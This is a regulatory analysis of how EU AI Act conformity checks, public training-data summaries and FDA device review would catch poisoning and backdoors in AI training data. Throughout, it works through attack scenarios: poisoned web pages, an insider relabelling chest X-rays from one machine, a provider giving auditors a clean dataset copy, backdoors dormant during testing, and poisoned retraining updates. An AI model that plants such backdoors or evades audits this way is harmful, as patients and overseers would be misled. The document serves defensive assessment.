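2. It examines its own technical file to assess whether the system complies.
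3. It verifies that the design and development process, and its plans for monitoring the system after sale, match the file.

The third step might help catch an insider if someone else carries it out. If the file describes a million CVs and the training run used 1,000,250, a careful colleague might notice the difference. But an insider who replaced 250 CVs instead of adding them would leave the total unchanged.

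A notified body has considerably more power. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body examines the file and gets full access to the training, validation and test sets where relevant and necessary for its work. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. It can visit the development premises, and it audits the quality management system periodically. If the training data do not meet the requirements, it must refuse the certificate, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

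The notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking compliance. Leaving the model until last makes sense for quality problems, which usually show up in the data or test results. It works less well for edited weights or a backdoor in a pre-trained model, because the provider's own data and ordinary test results may look normal. The notified body would then have little reason to claim that the other means had failed.

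Outside checking of biometric systems may fall once the standards are ready. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission itself adopts) may choose internal control. Other providers must go to a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

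Regulated products, such as AI medical devices, follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Any notified body involved has the same rights to data, tests and parameters as in Annex VII. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's Omnibus, manufacturers keep that option if the standards they have applied also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where an equally protective product law allows it to limit the AI Act's duties, including those in Articles 10 and 15. Anyone assessing a product will need to check whether those duties still apply in full.

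After sale, oversight passes to national market surveillance authorities, the public regulators that police products on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they have full access to the documentation and all three datasets where relevant and necessary. They can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the provider's material have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention the model's parameters, although the authorities also have general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation.

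The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, similar supervisory powers over many systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider developed. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. The office can also fine a company for supplying misleading information. These powers go well beyond reading documentation, but the office must first decide that a particular system is worth investigating.

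### The standards that will fill in the details

Articles 10 and 15 leave many technical details open, and European standards bodies are writing them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard as harmonised, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An assessor who wants to reject the provider's file then has to explain why following the standard was not enough.

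The draft cybersecurity standard is *prEN 18282*, written by CEN/CLC/JTC 21, a joint AI committee of two European standards organisations. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. Following the draft creates no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it.

The draft would still give an assessor far more to check than Annex IV does. It has separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and another set for model poisoning. It also covers testing a system's resistance to poisoning, and the provider would have to document the threats, measures and testing. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the file.

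The draft is as ambiguous about insiders as the Act is. In the introduction, CEN/CLC/JTC 21 repeats the Act's aim of resilience against "unauthorized third parties". But the draft's definition of model poisoning includes intentional manipulation of training processes by anyone, and mentions backdoors. The annex on organisational controls is only a recommendation, and the draft does not cover conventional security for the underlying computers. A provider could probably follow the standard without requiring a second person to approve changes to its training data.

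The same committee is also drafting prEN 18284, a standard on dataset quality and governance for Article 10. It too will create a presumption of conformity only after it is cited in the Official Journal. The cybersecurity draft expressly does not replace the data governance requirements, so an assessor will need to read the two together. If the dataset standard deals with errors and bias, and the cybersecurity standard with outside attackers, neither might cover an employee who falsifies data.

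Providers can also rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Under the AI Act's new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A recital in the EU's Omnibus limits this to requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity. An assessor should therefore check whether the declaration covers training data and pre-trained components. If it covers only software updates and network access, it is weak evidence that anyone considered poisoning.

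### The five cases under the Act

Article 15(5) applies most clearly to text planted by outsiders. If the CV tool was trained partly on careers websites and a stranger planted text there, the stranger is plainly an unauthorised third party. The provider has to consider measures to detect such text, and the assessor can check that the file describes them. But the Act does not require the measures to succeed. For this tool, only the provider judges before sale whether they were adequate, so the tampering would be discovered only if the provider's own screening caught it.

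Article 10 is more useful against tampering by a supplier. False ratings from a contractor are errors, even though the provider authorised the contractor to rate the applicants. If two people from different firms rate every CV and somebody investigates the disagreements, a single dishonest contractor is likely to be caught. Article 10 does not require double rating, but the file has to describe the labelling procedure, so an assessor can see whether the provider used it. Double rating would not help if the contractor left the ratings alone and added the phrase to the CVs of strong applicants.

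Whether the Act requires any defence against insider tampering depends on how Article 15(5) is interpreted, which is disputed. Internal control might expose an insider, because the provider has to compare the development process with the technical documentation, but the comparison needs a trustworthy earlier version of the data. An assessor can ask for hashes recorded on the day the data was delivered, but a provider that has none has not necessarily broken any rule.

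The Act covers tampering inherited from another model but would seldom expose the backdoor. Article 15(5) mentions pre-trained components, Annex IV requires the provider to disclose them, and the written agreement under Article 25(4) may give the provider access to the supplier's information. General-purpose models are subject to separate documentation duties. But the supplier may not know about the backdoor, and the provider may receive an accurate description of an already poisoned model. If another model generated part of the training data, the reference to "origin of data" in Article 10 should lead the provider to record which model.

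A provider that planted a behaviour in its own system would easily pass internal control, because it checks the file itself. A notified body is harder to deceive because it can inspect the data and run its own tests. But it gets the datasets from the provider, and Annex VII has no procedure for confirming that they are the ones used in training, so a dishonest provider could pass by handing over a clean copy. Officials who searched the company's premises might find the original dataset or messages about the plan, but they would probably search only after a complaint or a whistleblower's report.

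## Reading the public data summaries of general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. The company that sells the CV tool may have only lightly fine-tuned such a model. In that case, most of the training data belongs to the model's developer, whom the tool's assessor never meets.

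The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Article 53 requires a developer to keep technical documentation and provide it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The developer must also give a shorter set of information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. An assessor outside government will usually have only the public summary, and perhaps the shorter set if a company building on the model shares it.

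The documentation for authorities is the most detailed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page lists its minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". These include the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them, and its measures for detecting unsuitable sources. That last item comes closest to covering poisoning, but a developer could satisfy it by describing a spam filter. Annex XII, which governs the information for other companies, covers the type and provenance of the data and how the developer curated them, but not measures for detecting unsuitable sources.

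### What the public summary contains

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how much detail a summary must give. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and every kind of source. But the law requires it to be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", so developers do not have to list individual works or say how much of each source they used.

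For the total amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The detail about sources depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning over 3% of the public data of that type (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
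| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer scraped itself | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, months of collection, kinds of site, and the largest domains |
| Data from the developer's users | Whether it used them, and which services they came from |
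| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated them, if on the market; some information about other models |

The developer ranks all the domains it scraped by the amount of content taken from each and lists the top 10% of those domains. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large developer scraped 20 million domains, it would list two million, while a small company that scraped the same sites would list 1,000. Both lists would give only domains, such as "example.com", not page addresses.

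### Poisoned pages on a small website

Suppose a stranger breaks into a small website about rare medicines and adds 250 poisoned pages, the number that worked in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues. At the average length in that experiment, they would total about 420,000 tokens. A developer then scrapes the site and trains a model on the pages.

Those tokens would almost never move the total into a different size box. The crawler's name and the collection period would stay the same, and the developer would describe the type of site as "health information" with or without the new pages. The template also has a section on removing illegal content, but false or strange text about medicines is not necessarily illegal, and the section excludes the filters developers use to select good data.

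Only the list of domains might change. If the site was just below the cut-off, 250 long pages could push it into the top 10%, and its name would appear among two million others. A reader would have no reason to look at it. To avoid being listed at all, an attacker could spread the pages over many small sites.

The site might not appear in the summary even if it were large. Many developers get web text from Common Crawl, and the template treats a Common Crawl snapshot as a public dataset, not as scraping by the developer. The summary would then link to Common Crawl without listing the domains for that text. Someone who already knew what to search for could follow the link and search the snapshot.

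### Suppliers, insiders and parent models

The summary is even less helpful with tampering by a supplier, because the Commission protects commercial relationships. A developer that licensed medical articles from a publisher need not name the publisher. Data labelled by contractors go under "other sources", where the developer's narrative description need not name the contractors. If a labelling firm turned out to be dishonest, the public could not tell from the summaries which models it had worked on.

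An insider can also alter a named public dataset without making the summary false. Under the template, filtering or preparing a dataset does not create a new dataset that the developer must disclose. The developer would link to the clean original, and the altered copy used in training would stay inside the company.

The template is more informative about inherited tampering. If a developer built its model by modifying another general-purpose model on the EU market, it must name that model and link to its summary where one exists. It must also name the general-purpose models on the market that generated its synthetic data. This is close to what Banerjee and Aarne want for subliminal learning, except that the models are listed for the whole training set rather than for each sample.

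The template has two gaps. A developer reports AI-generated text in somebody else's public dataset as public data, so the model that wrote it may go unnamed. The template also leaves out the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". A developer that had a model reword its web pages might argue that this was cleaning, even though faithful paraphrases passed a trait from one model to another in one of the subliminal learning experiments.

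### What a hospital software firm can ask for

Suppose a firm sells hospitals a program that uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters. The model has a backdoor that makes it leave out a warning about drug interactions when a patient's notes contain a certain phrase.

Under Article 53, the firm is entitled to information that gives it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and lets it meet its own duties under the Act. It can ask about the provenance of the training data and how the developer curated them. The developer may protect trade secrets, and Article 53 does not entitle the firm to the data, the training logs or the fuller documentation that authorities can request. If the program counts as a high-risk system, the written agreement under Article 25(4) may give the firm more technical access and help.

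The firm would probably receive a document describing the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and its data in general terms. The firm could also ask which models generated the synthetic data and whether the developer tested for planted behaviour, but it would have to take most of the answers on trust.

A firm that downloads a model can inspect its weights and check the file's hash, though a hash check won't reveal a backdoor planted before release. A firm that sends its requests to the developer's servers can only test the model's answers.

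A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, must still publish the summary. However, it is exempt from supplying the documentation for authorities and for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. The firm can therefore examine a downloadable model, but may get less documentation for it than for a closed model that it cannot examine.

If the firm modifies the model substantially enough to become the provider of a new general-purpose model, the firm must publish a summary too. That summary names the original model but covers only the data the firm added. An assessor who reads only the firm's summary would miss all the pretraining data.

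A firm that gets poor answers can report the developer. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on these models, alongside tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

### Security duties for the most capable models

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which are models that are very capable or have a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. According to the European Commission's outline, these developers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

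Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "filtering and cleaning training data" among the chapter's safety measures and "protection against insider threats" among its security measures. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds encryption of unreleased weights and limits on unmonitored internal access to them.

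The chapter covers insiders more clearly than Article 15, where the phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves room for dispute. Limits on access to the weights protect against employees who want to copy or edit them, but not against an employee who poisons the data before training starts. An assessor dealing with a signatory should ask whether each of the chapter's insider measures applies to people who can change training data, and how the developer checks those data for signs of tampering. Filtering alone is not a sufficient answer, since a developer may filter only for dangerous knowledge or poor writing.

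METR reports that the security measures also exempt models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. This makes sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free to download. It makes much less sense for sabotage, because an attacker could still put a backdoor in a weaker model that a hospital depends on.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires public disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes it as a duty to post high-level summaries of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems or services, and compares the policymakers' aim to a nutrition label. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (January 2026) reported that the first disclosures, from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, were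 general.

A California disclosure is mainly useful to an assessor for comparison with the EU summary of the same model. If a developer reports synthetic data in the California disclosure but ticks "no" for it on the EU template, someone should ask why. If the two documents match, that is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same company wrote both.

### What developers have published

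The largest developers were slow to use the EU template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not presented as a public summary.

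All five summaries were graded on 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did worst, with 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft answered the question of whether public data was used in training by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure whether the documents are clear, complete and easy to use. Nobody compared the documents with the training data, so a summary for a poisoned model could still get a high grade.

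By August more summaries had been published. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same research group, counts 39. Comparing the published summaries, Maynard notes that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered "yes" to every category of source. Those answers are probably accurate, but an assessor can learn almost nothing from them about how one model's data differ from another's. Google answered only three of the six questions.

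The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, including developers that had not published a summary. It separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an enforcement test arising from incidents at AI laboratories. By then, enforcement had addressed training data mainly as a copyright issue.

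### The case for the summaries

The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed security measure. The AI Office will check whether developers have filled it in correctly, but not whether they used particular works. A template for finding sabotage would have asked for other information, such as dates and hashes for each file.

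The summaries may still deter some dishonesty, because the developer publishes them under its own name and a breach can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An employee who knows that a summary is false can also report it. These risks discourage a company from lying about its sources, but they are a weaker deterrent against planting a backdoor, which it can do without writing anything false in the summary.

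Outside researchers get more from the summaries. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that people who know where training data come from can examine how the data affect a model's behaviour. Because the summaries link to large public datasets, a researcher can download one and search it for planted text. If they find any, they can look up which developers named that dataset. This works best for a model like Apertus, whose developer reported using only public datasets.

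The owner of the website about rare medicines may also be able to find out which developers scraped it. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain that the summary does not list. The owner would first have to discover the break-in and find the poisoned pages, then ask each developer, and developers don't have to answer.

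## Checking an AI medical device

The company behind the CV tool can assess its own product, but a company that sells diagnostic software usually has to convince an outside reviewer first. In the United States, that reviewer works for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only some health care AI as medical devices. Software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays counts as a device, but software that schedules operating rooms probably doesn't, so an FDA reviewer may never ask about the scheduling software's training data.

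A device manufacturer sends FDA a marketing submission. In the most common type, called a 510(k), the manufacturer argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. An AI device can qualify by comparison with an older device that has no AI, if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

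### What the law requires and what FDA recommends

The rules behind a submission differ in legal force:

- Law: Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity duties for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. FDA's quality management regulation, which took effect in its current form on 2 February 2026, makes the international standard ISO 13485 binding on device manufacturers.
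- Final guidance: FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how manufacturers can meet section 524B. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans for updating AI devices after sale. A manufacturer may use other methods if they satisfy the law.
- Draft guidance: FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) has the most detailed questions about training data.
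- Voluntary industry documents: these include CR515:2025, a consensus report from the standards association AAMI.

FDA published the draft guidance in January 2025. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as only a second-tier goal. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the agency had made it a top priority for the next 12 months. The guidance was therefore still a draft in October 2026, and ignoring it breaks no rule. Even in final guidance, "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement. A reviewer can still ask for the same information when a decision on the device depends on it.

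### Questions about hospitals, labels and test data

Suppose a manufacturer trains its pneumonia software on X-rays from five hospitals and follows the FDA's draft closely. It names each hospital, uses the same identifier for it throughout the submission, and gives the dates of collection. The FDA reviewer then has more detail about where the data came from than the EU AI Act's technical file requires, which is only a general description.

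The manufacturer also describes how it cleaned, split and stored the data, including its version control (keeping successive versions of a dataset and a record of the changes between them). Version control can expose an insider who alters labels after the first version, but not a hospital that altered them before delivery.

FDA asks about the expertise and instructions of the annotators who label the data, how the manufacturer checks their work, and how it settles disagreements. It recommends that each annotator work without knowing what the others decided. It also asks for a plan to handle incorrect labels. If a panel of clinicians determined each patient's true condition, the manufacturer should state how many took part, their qualifications and how much their judgments varied.

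Independent labelling is the draft's best protection against a dishonest supplier, because someone who falsifies labels will disagree with honest colleagues. But a manufacturer can answer these questions with a single agreement rate for the whole dataset, which would hide a problem at one hospital. An assessor should ask for the rate at each site and for each annotator. The assessor should also ask whether the plan for incorrect annotations includes finding their cause, since a manufacturer could correct the labels without investigating why one hospital had so many wrong.

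The quality assurance item in FDA's draft covers controls against "human error during data acquisition". A manufacturer might answer that its staff check for missing files and duplicate patients. Deliberately falsifying labels isn't an error, and these checks can easily miss it because it need not remove files or create duplicates. The draft covers deliberate attacks in its cybersecurity section, and a different team at the manufacturer may well write the response to that section. The data scientists may assume that the security engineers have covered false labels, while the security engineers concentrate on break-ins.

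The draft is stricter about test data. It says the manufacturer should keep test data away from the people developing the model and should generally get it from different sites than the training data. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants results broken down by patient group, hospital and equipment.

### A chest X-ray model with one dishonest hospital

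A worked example shows how much the outside hospitals can help. The figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Each of the five hospitals contributes 20,000 X-rays, of which 2,000 show pneumonia. Only the fifth hospital has a certain make of portable X-ray machine, which staff take to the bedside of very ill patients. The machine produced 2,500 of the hospital's X-rays, and 500 of those show pneumonia. An employee relabels 400 of the 500 as healthy.

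| Share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All five hospitals | 10% | 9.6% |
| The fifth hospital | 10% | 8% |
| The fifth hospital's portable machine | 20% | 4% |

The first two changes look like ordinary variation between hospitals. The third is suspicious, because images from a machine used for very ill patients should show pneumonia more often than average. Nobody will notice unless the manufacturer counts the labels for each machine separately. FDA asks how the data are distributed across important characteristics, including equipment.

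The model may learn that X-rays with this machine's typical contrast and grain usually show healthy patients. A test on X-rays held back at random from the same five hospitals would count its answers as correct when they match the false labels.

Now suppose the manufacturer tests the model at three other hospitals, each with 100 correctly labelled pneumonia cases. One hospital took half of its X-rays of these cases on the same make of portable machine, and the other two took none on it. The model finds 20% of the cases X-rayed on that machine and 90% of the rest, so it finds 55 cases at the first hospital and 90 at each of the others. It finds 78% overall, and breaking the results down by hospital and machine shows that the portable machine's X-rays account for the lower rate.

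If none of the three test hospitals has that machine, the model finds 90% at all of them and the tampering stays hidden, even though the hospitals are independent, honest and geographically diverse. The first patients harmed would be at customers' hospitals that have the machine.

Even a poor result wouldn't prove sabotage. The manufacturer would probably conclude that the model had seen too few pneumonia cases from portable machines, and might ask the fifth hospital for more. It could discover the wrong labels by having outside radiologists re-read some of that hospital's portable X-rays. Of the 2,400 that the hospital labelled healthy, 400 show pneumonia, so a random sample of 30 would contain about five missed cases. A random 30 from all the X-rays labelled healthy in the dataset would probably contain none.

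Other forms of the attack change the result:

- If all five hospitals had used the machine, correct labels from the other four might have outweighed the false ones. The attack would then have been weaker.
- If the employee had added a tiny artificial mark to the X-rays, like the nine-pixel trigger that Nwadike and colleagues used, no honest hospital's X-rays would contain it. Testing at more hospitals wouldn't help.
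- If a dishonest labelling firm worked on both the training and the test data, it could falsify both. Different hospitals would give no protection, so the assessor should ask whether the same people labelled the two sets.

FDA warns of a similar problem with accidental patterns. In an example from its draft, one instrument imaged all the diseased patients in a dataset, so the model learns to recognise the instrument. The agency adds that this mistake is particularly hard to find if the test data contain the same misleading pattern.

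### What the submission covers on data poisoning

Section XII of the draft, on cybersecurity, lists data poisoning first among seven risks. FDA describes it as deliberately injecting "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". Under a separate heading on bias, the agency mentions backdoors planted during training and biases carried over from pre-trained models. The description of poisoning doesn't depend on who the attacker is, so it avoids the argument over "unauthorised third parties" in the EU AI Act. But the draft attributes every risk on the list to "cyber threats", which a manufacturer could take to mean only computer intrusion.

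The tests FDA asks for are less helpful. At a minimum, the manufacturer should do fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed input to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. But the employee at the fifth hospital sent well-formed X-rays and didn't break in. The manufacturer should also describe its access controls, encryption and removal of patients' identities. These measures protect the data from outsiders, but the employee was allowed to handle the data.

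The draft has a separate list of defences to "consider" against poisoning:

- Validating, authenticating and cleaning the data could help if validation includes an expert looking at the X-rays again.
- Anomaly detection could find the low pneumonia rate on the portable machine, provided that somebody compares machines.
- Cryptographic hashes would expose changes made after delivery.
- Adversarial training teaches a model with deliberately misleading examples. It mainly protects against manipulated inputs during use and wouldn't correct 400 false labels.

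FDA also suggests watermarking to counter attacks that use forged data to distort a model. A watermark can prove who owns a model, but it can't detect tampering with the training labels.

FDA writes in the final guidance that cryptographic authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". The agency is discussing data that a device receives, but the same is true of the fifth hospital's labels.

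### Threat models and suppliers

The FDA recommends that every submission include a threat model, an analysis of how someone could attack the device and what would stop them. The threat model should cover risks from the supply chain, manufacturing, installation and maintenance, and state its assumptions. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume, for example, that an attacker controls the hospital's network.

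In the guidance, FDA also says that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from historical data, so manufacturers should instead judge how easily somebody could exploit a weakness. This helps answer a manufacturer who dismisses poisoning because there are hardly any confirmed cases. If one hospital employee can change labels without a second person seeing them, that weakness is easy to exploit, whether or not anyone has done so before.

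An assessor can check whether the threat model covers staff at contributing hospitals, labelling contractors, and the manufacturer's employees who can change training data. A threat model that starts with the finished device, as one for an ordinary infusion pump might, will leave out all three groups.

ISO 13485 also requires a manufacturer to make sure its suppliers meet its requirements. FDA's regulation incorporates the standard, so this is a legal duty. FDA discusses it mainly for third-party software, but a paid labelling contractor is probably a supplier too. It is less clear whether a hospital that shares X-rays under a research agreement is one. A careful manufacturer would put the same conditions in either contract, including the right to inspect original images and labelling records.

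### The software list that section 524B requires

Section 524B requires manufacturers of internet-capable devices to provide a software bill of materials, or SBOM. FDA interprets "internet-capable" so broadly that even a USB port can be enough. The list must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. FDA also asks whether each component's maker still maintains it, when support will end, and which known vulnerabilities it has.

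The SBOM for the pneumonia software might list an operating system, a library for opening medical images and the machine-learning framework PyTorch. If somebody later finds a flaw in the image library, the manufacturer and its customers can quickly identify the affected devices.

The law and the guidance do not require the SBOM to list datasets, so a submission can include a complete SBOM without showing where the training data came from. The five hospitals, their 100,000 X-rays and the labels don't appear in it, so relabelling 400 X-rays would leave every entry correct. A manufacturer might list a pre-trained model as a software component, but FDA doesn't ask for that model's training data in the SBOM.

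### Pre-trained models and public datasets

The draft AI guidance is more useful here than the SBOM. If the manufacturer started from a pre-trained model, FDA asks which dataset the model's developer used and how the manufacturer obtained the model, and the reviewer can then investigate the answers.

A manufacturer that uses an existing database should explain why the database is appropriate, normally by discussing the patients, the equipment and the image quality. FDA does not ask who could have added or replaced images before the manufacturer downloaded them, which someone worried about outsiders planting images would also want to know.

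### When the manufacturer or its staff are dishonest

One request in the draft could, in principle, expose tampering inside the company. FDA wants the model described in enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". Outside experts could use that description to train a second model on the recorded data and compare it with the original. If the two behaved very differently, someone might have edited the original's weights or used data missing from the file. Small differences would be normal, since two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical models.

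The FDA doesn't ask anyone to make this comparison. It recommends describing the training data, but a description isn't enough to repeat the training. In a 510(k) review, the agency also generally doesn't assess whether the manufacturer complies with the quality management regulation, although its inspectors can visit the company separately.

A manufacturer that planted a backdoor could run a fair test at honest hospitals and report the true results, because the backdoor would stay dormant during the test. It might have to lie only when describing its training data. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, which may deter the company, but the reviewer would have little chance of noticing the lie.

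### Retraining without a new review

Many manufacturers want to improve their models after sale. A predetermined change control plan lets them do so without a new marketing application for each covered change, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency added a section on version control when it first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024.

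The pneumonia software's plan might allow retraining every six months on new X-rays from the same five hospitals, as long as the model still finds 90% of cases in a fixed test set. The employee at the fifth hospital could then tamper with the training data twice a year, and no FDA reviewer would see the new labels before the update reached patients. If the test set contains no X-rays from the portable machine, every poisoned update will pass.

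Abtahi and colleagues describe one hypothetical attack in which an insider adds altered images to a hospital's digital image archive. The hospital keeps retraining a pneumonia model on images from that archive.

When an update still needs a new submission, FDA's cybersecurity guidance may reduce the paperwork. FDA lists examples of changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's architecture, structure or connectivity. Retraining fits that description well, since it changes only the model's weights. For such changes, the manufacturer can refer to its earlier vulnerability plan, report any critical vulnerabilities and supply the software bill of materials (SBOM), instead of providing the full set of security documents again.

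That makes sense for ordinary hacking, because new weights don't open a new network connection, but less sense for poisoning, because the attacker tampers with the new data itself. FDA writes only that such changes "could" be unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it reserves the right to consider known concerns, so a reviewer has grounds to ask how the manufacturer checked the new data. The best time to ask is before approving the plan, when the reviewer can still insist on label checks for every hospital and every new batch.

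### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers the pneumonia software, and a separate regulation covers laboratory tests. A manufacturer of diagnostic software normally needs a certificate from a notified body. The 2017 regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in risk management and information security, and to protect it against unauthorised access. Unlike FDA's draft, the regulation has no detailed list of questions about training data.

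Besides reviewing the file, the notified body must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and it can extend these visits to suppliers where appropriate. Inspectors at a labelling firm could compare the original labels with those the firm delivered. They would need a reason to do so, though, because on an ordinary visit they mainly check whether the company follows its quality procedures.

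The AI Act would add its own duties on data and poisoning from August 2028. EU lawmakers kept medical devices under the Act when they amended it in July 2026, but let the Commission limit duties that device law already covers equally well.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of the two device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, which goes further. It would move them to the part of the AI Act's Annex I to which most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through device law instead. The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council.

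If the proposal passes unchanged, the manufacturer of the pneumonia software would no longer have to meet Articles 10 and 15 directly. A notified body could still ask about poisoning as part of risk management and information security, but it could no longer rely on the one provision that names it. How much protection is lost would depend on what the Commission writes to replace that provision. Anyone assessing a device in 2028 will have to check which rules apply on the day it goes on sale.

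The EU is also building the European Health Data Space, which will make health records from 27 countries available for research and product development. Abtahi and colleagues warn that it could give attackers many new places to insert data. They want the Commission to include security requirements in the detailed rules due by March 2027. Access to more countries' data could also help an honest manufacturer find a test hospital with the right portable machine.

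### Whether privacy law makes poisoning harder to find

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law unintentionally protects people who poison training data. To find coordinated tampering, investigators may have to compare many patients' records across several hospitals, but the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both restrict such comparisons. Investigators may then be unable to justify the comparison without evidence of tampering that only the comparison could provide.

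In one scenario described by researchers, someone recruits 200 to 500 people to pose as patients, visiting clinics over 12 to 18 months and describing scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software records what they say, and hospitals later train diagnostic models on the records. Fraud checks find nothing because the visits are real and the bills are accurate. The researchers estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but they give the scenario their lowest confidence rating and note that it has no precedent.

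HIPAA allows more investigation than the argument suggests. A hospital may use its own records for "health care operations" without asking each patient, and these operations include quality assessment and fraud detection. The fifth hospital could therefore re-read its own X-rays. A hospital can generally share identifiable records for another hospital's quality checks only if both have treated or otherwise dealt with the patient. However, a contractor that works for several hospitals may combine their records to analyse their operations. HIPAA also doesn't restrict properly de-identified data.

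The GDPR gives health data special protection. Abtahi and colleagues, citing Articles 6, 9 and 22, state that automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects requires explicit consent. Article 22 concerns decisions about a person that a computer makes alone, and counting pneumonia labels by hospital and machine makes no decision about any patient. Abtahi and colleagues also acknowledge that parts of Articles 6 and 9 permit processing for legitimate security interests. One of these, Article 9(2)(i), allows the use of health data to ensure the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. National laws differ, so a manufacturer with hospitals in several countries may need a separate legal opinion for each country.

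The team concedes much of this, describing the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". It also reports, citing only one article from 2019, that most US institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for anomalies because they fear breaking the rules. The claim is plausible, since a hospital lawyer has more to lose from a privacy complaint than from an undetected poisoning attack.

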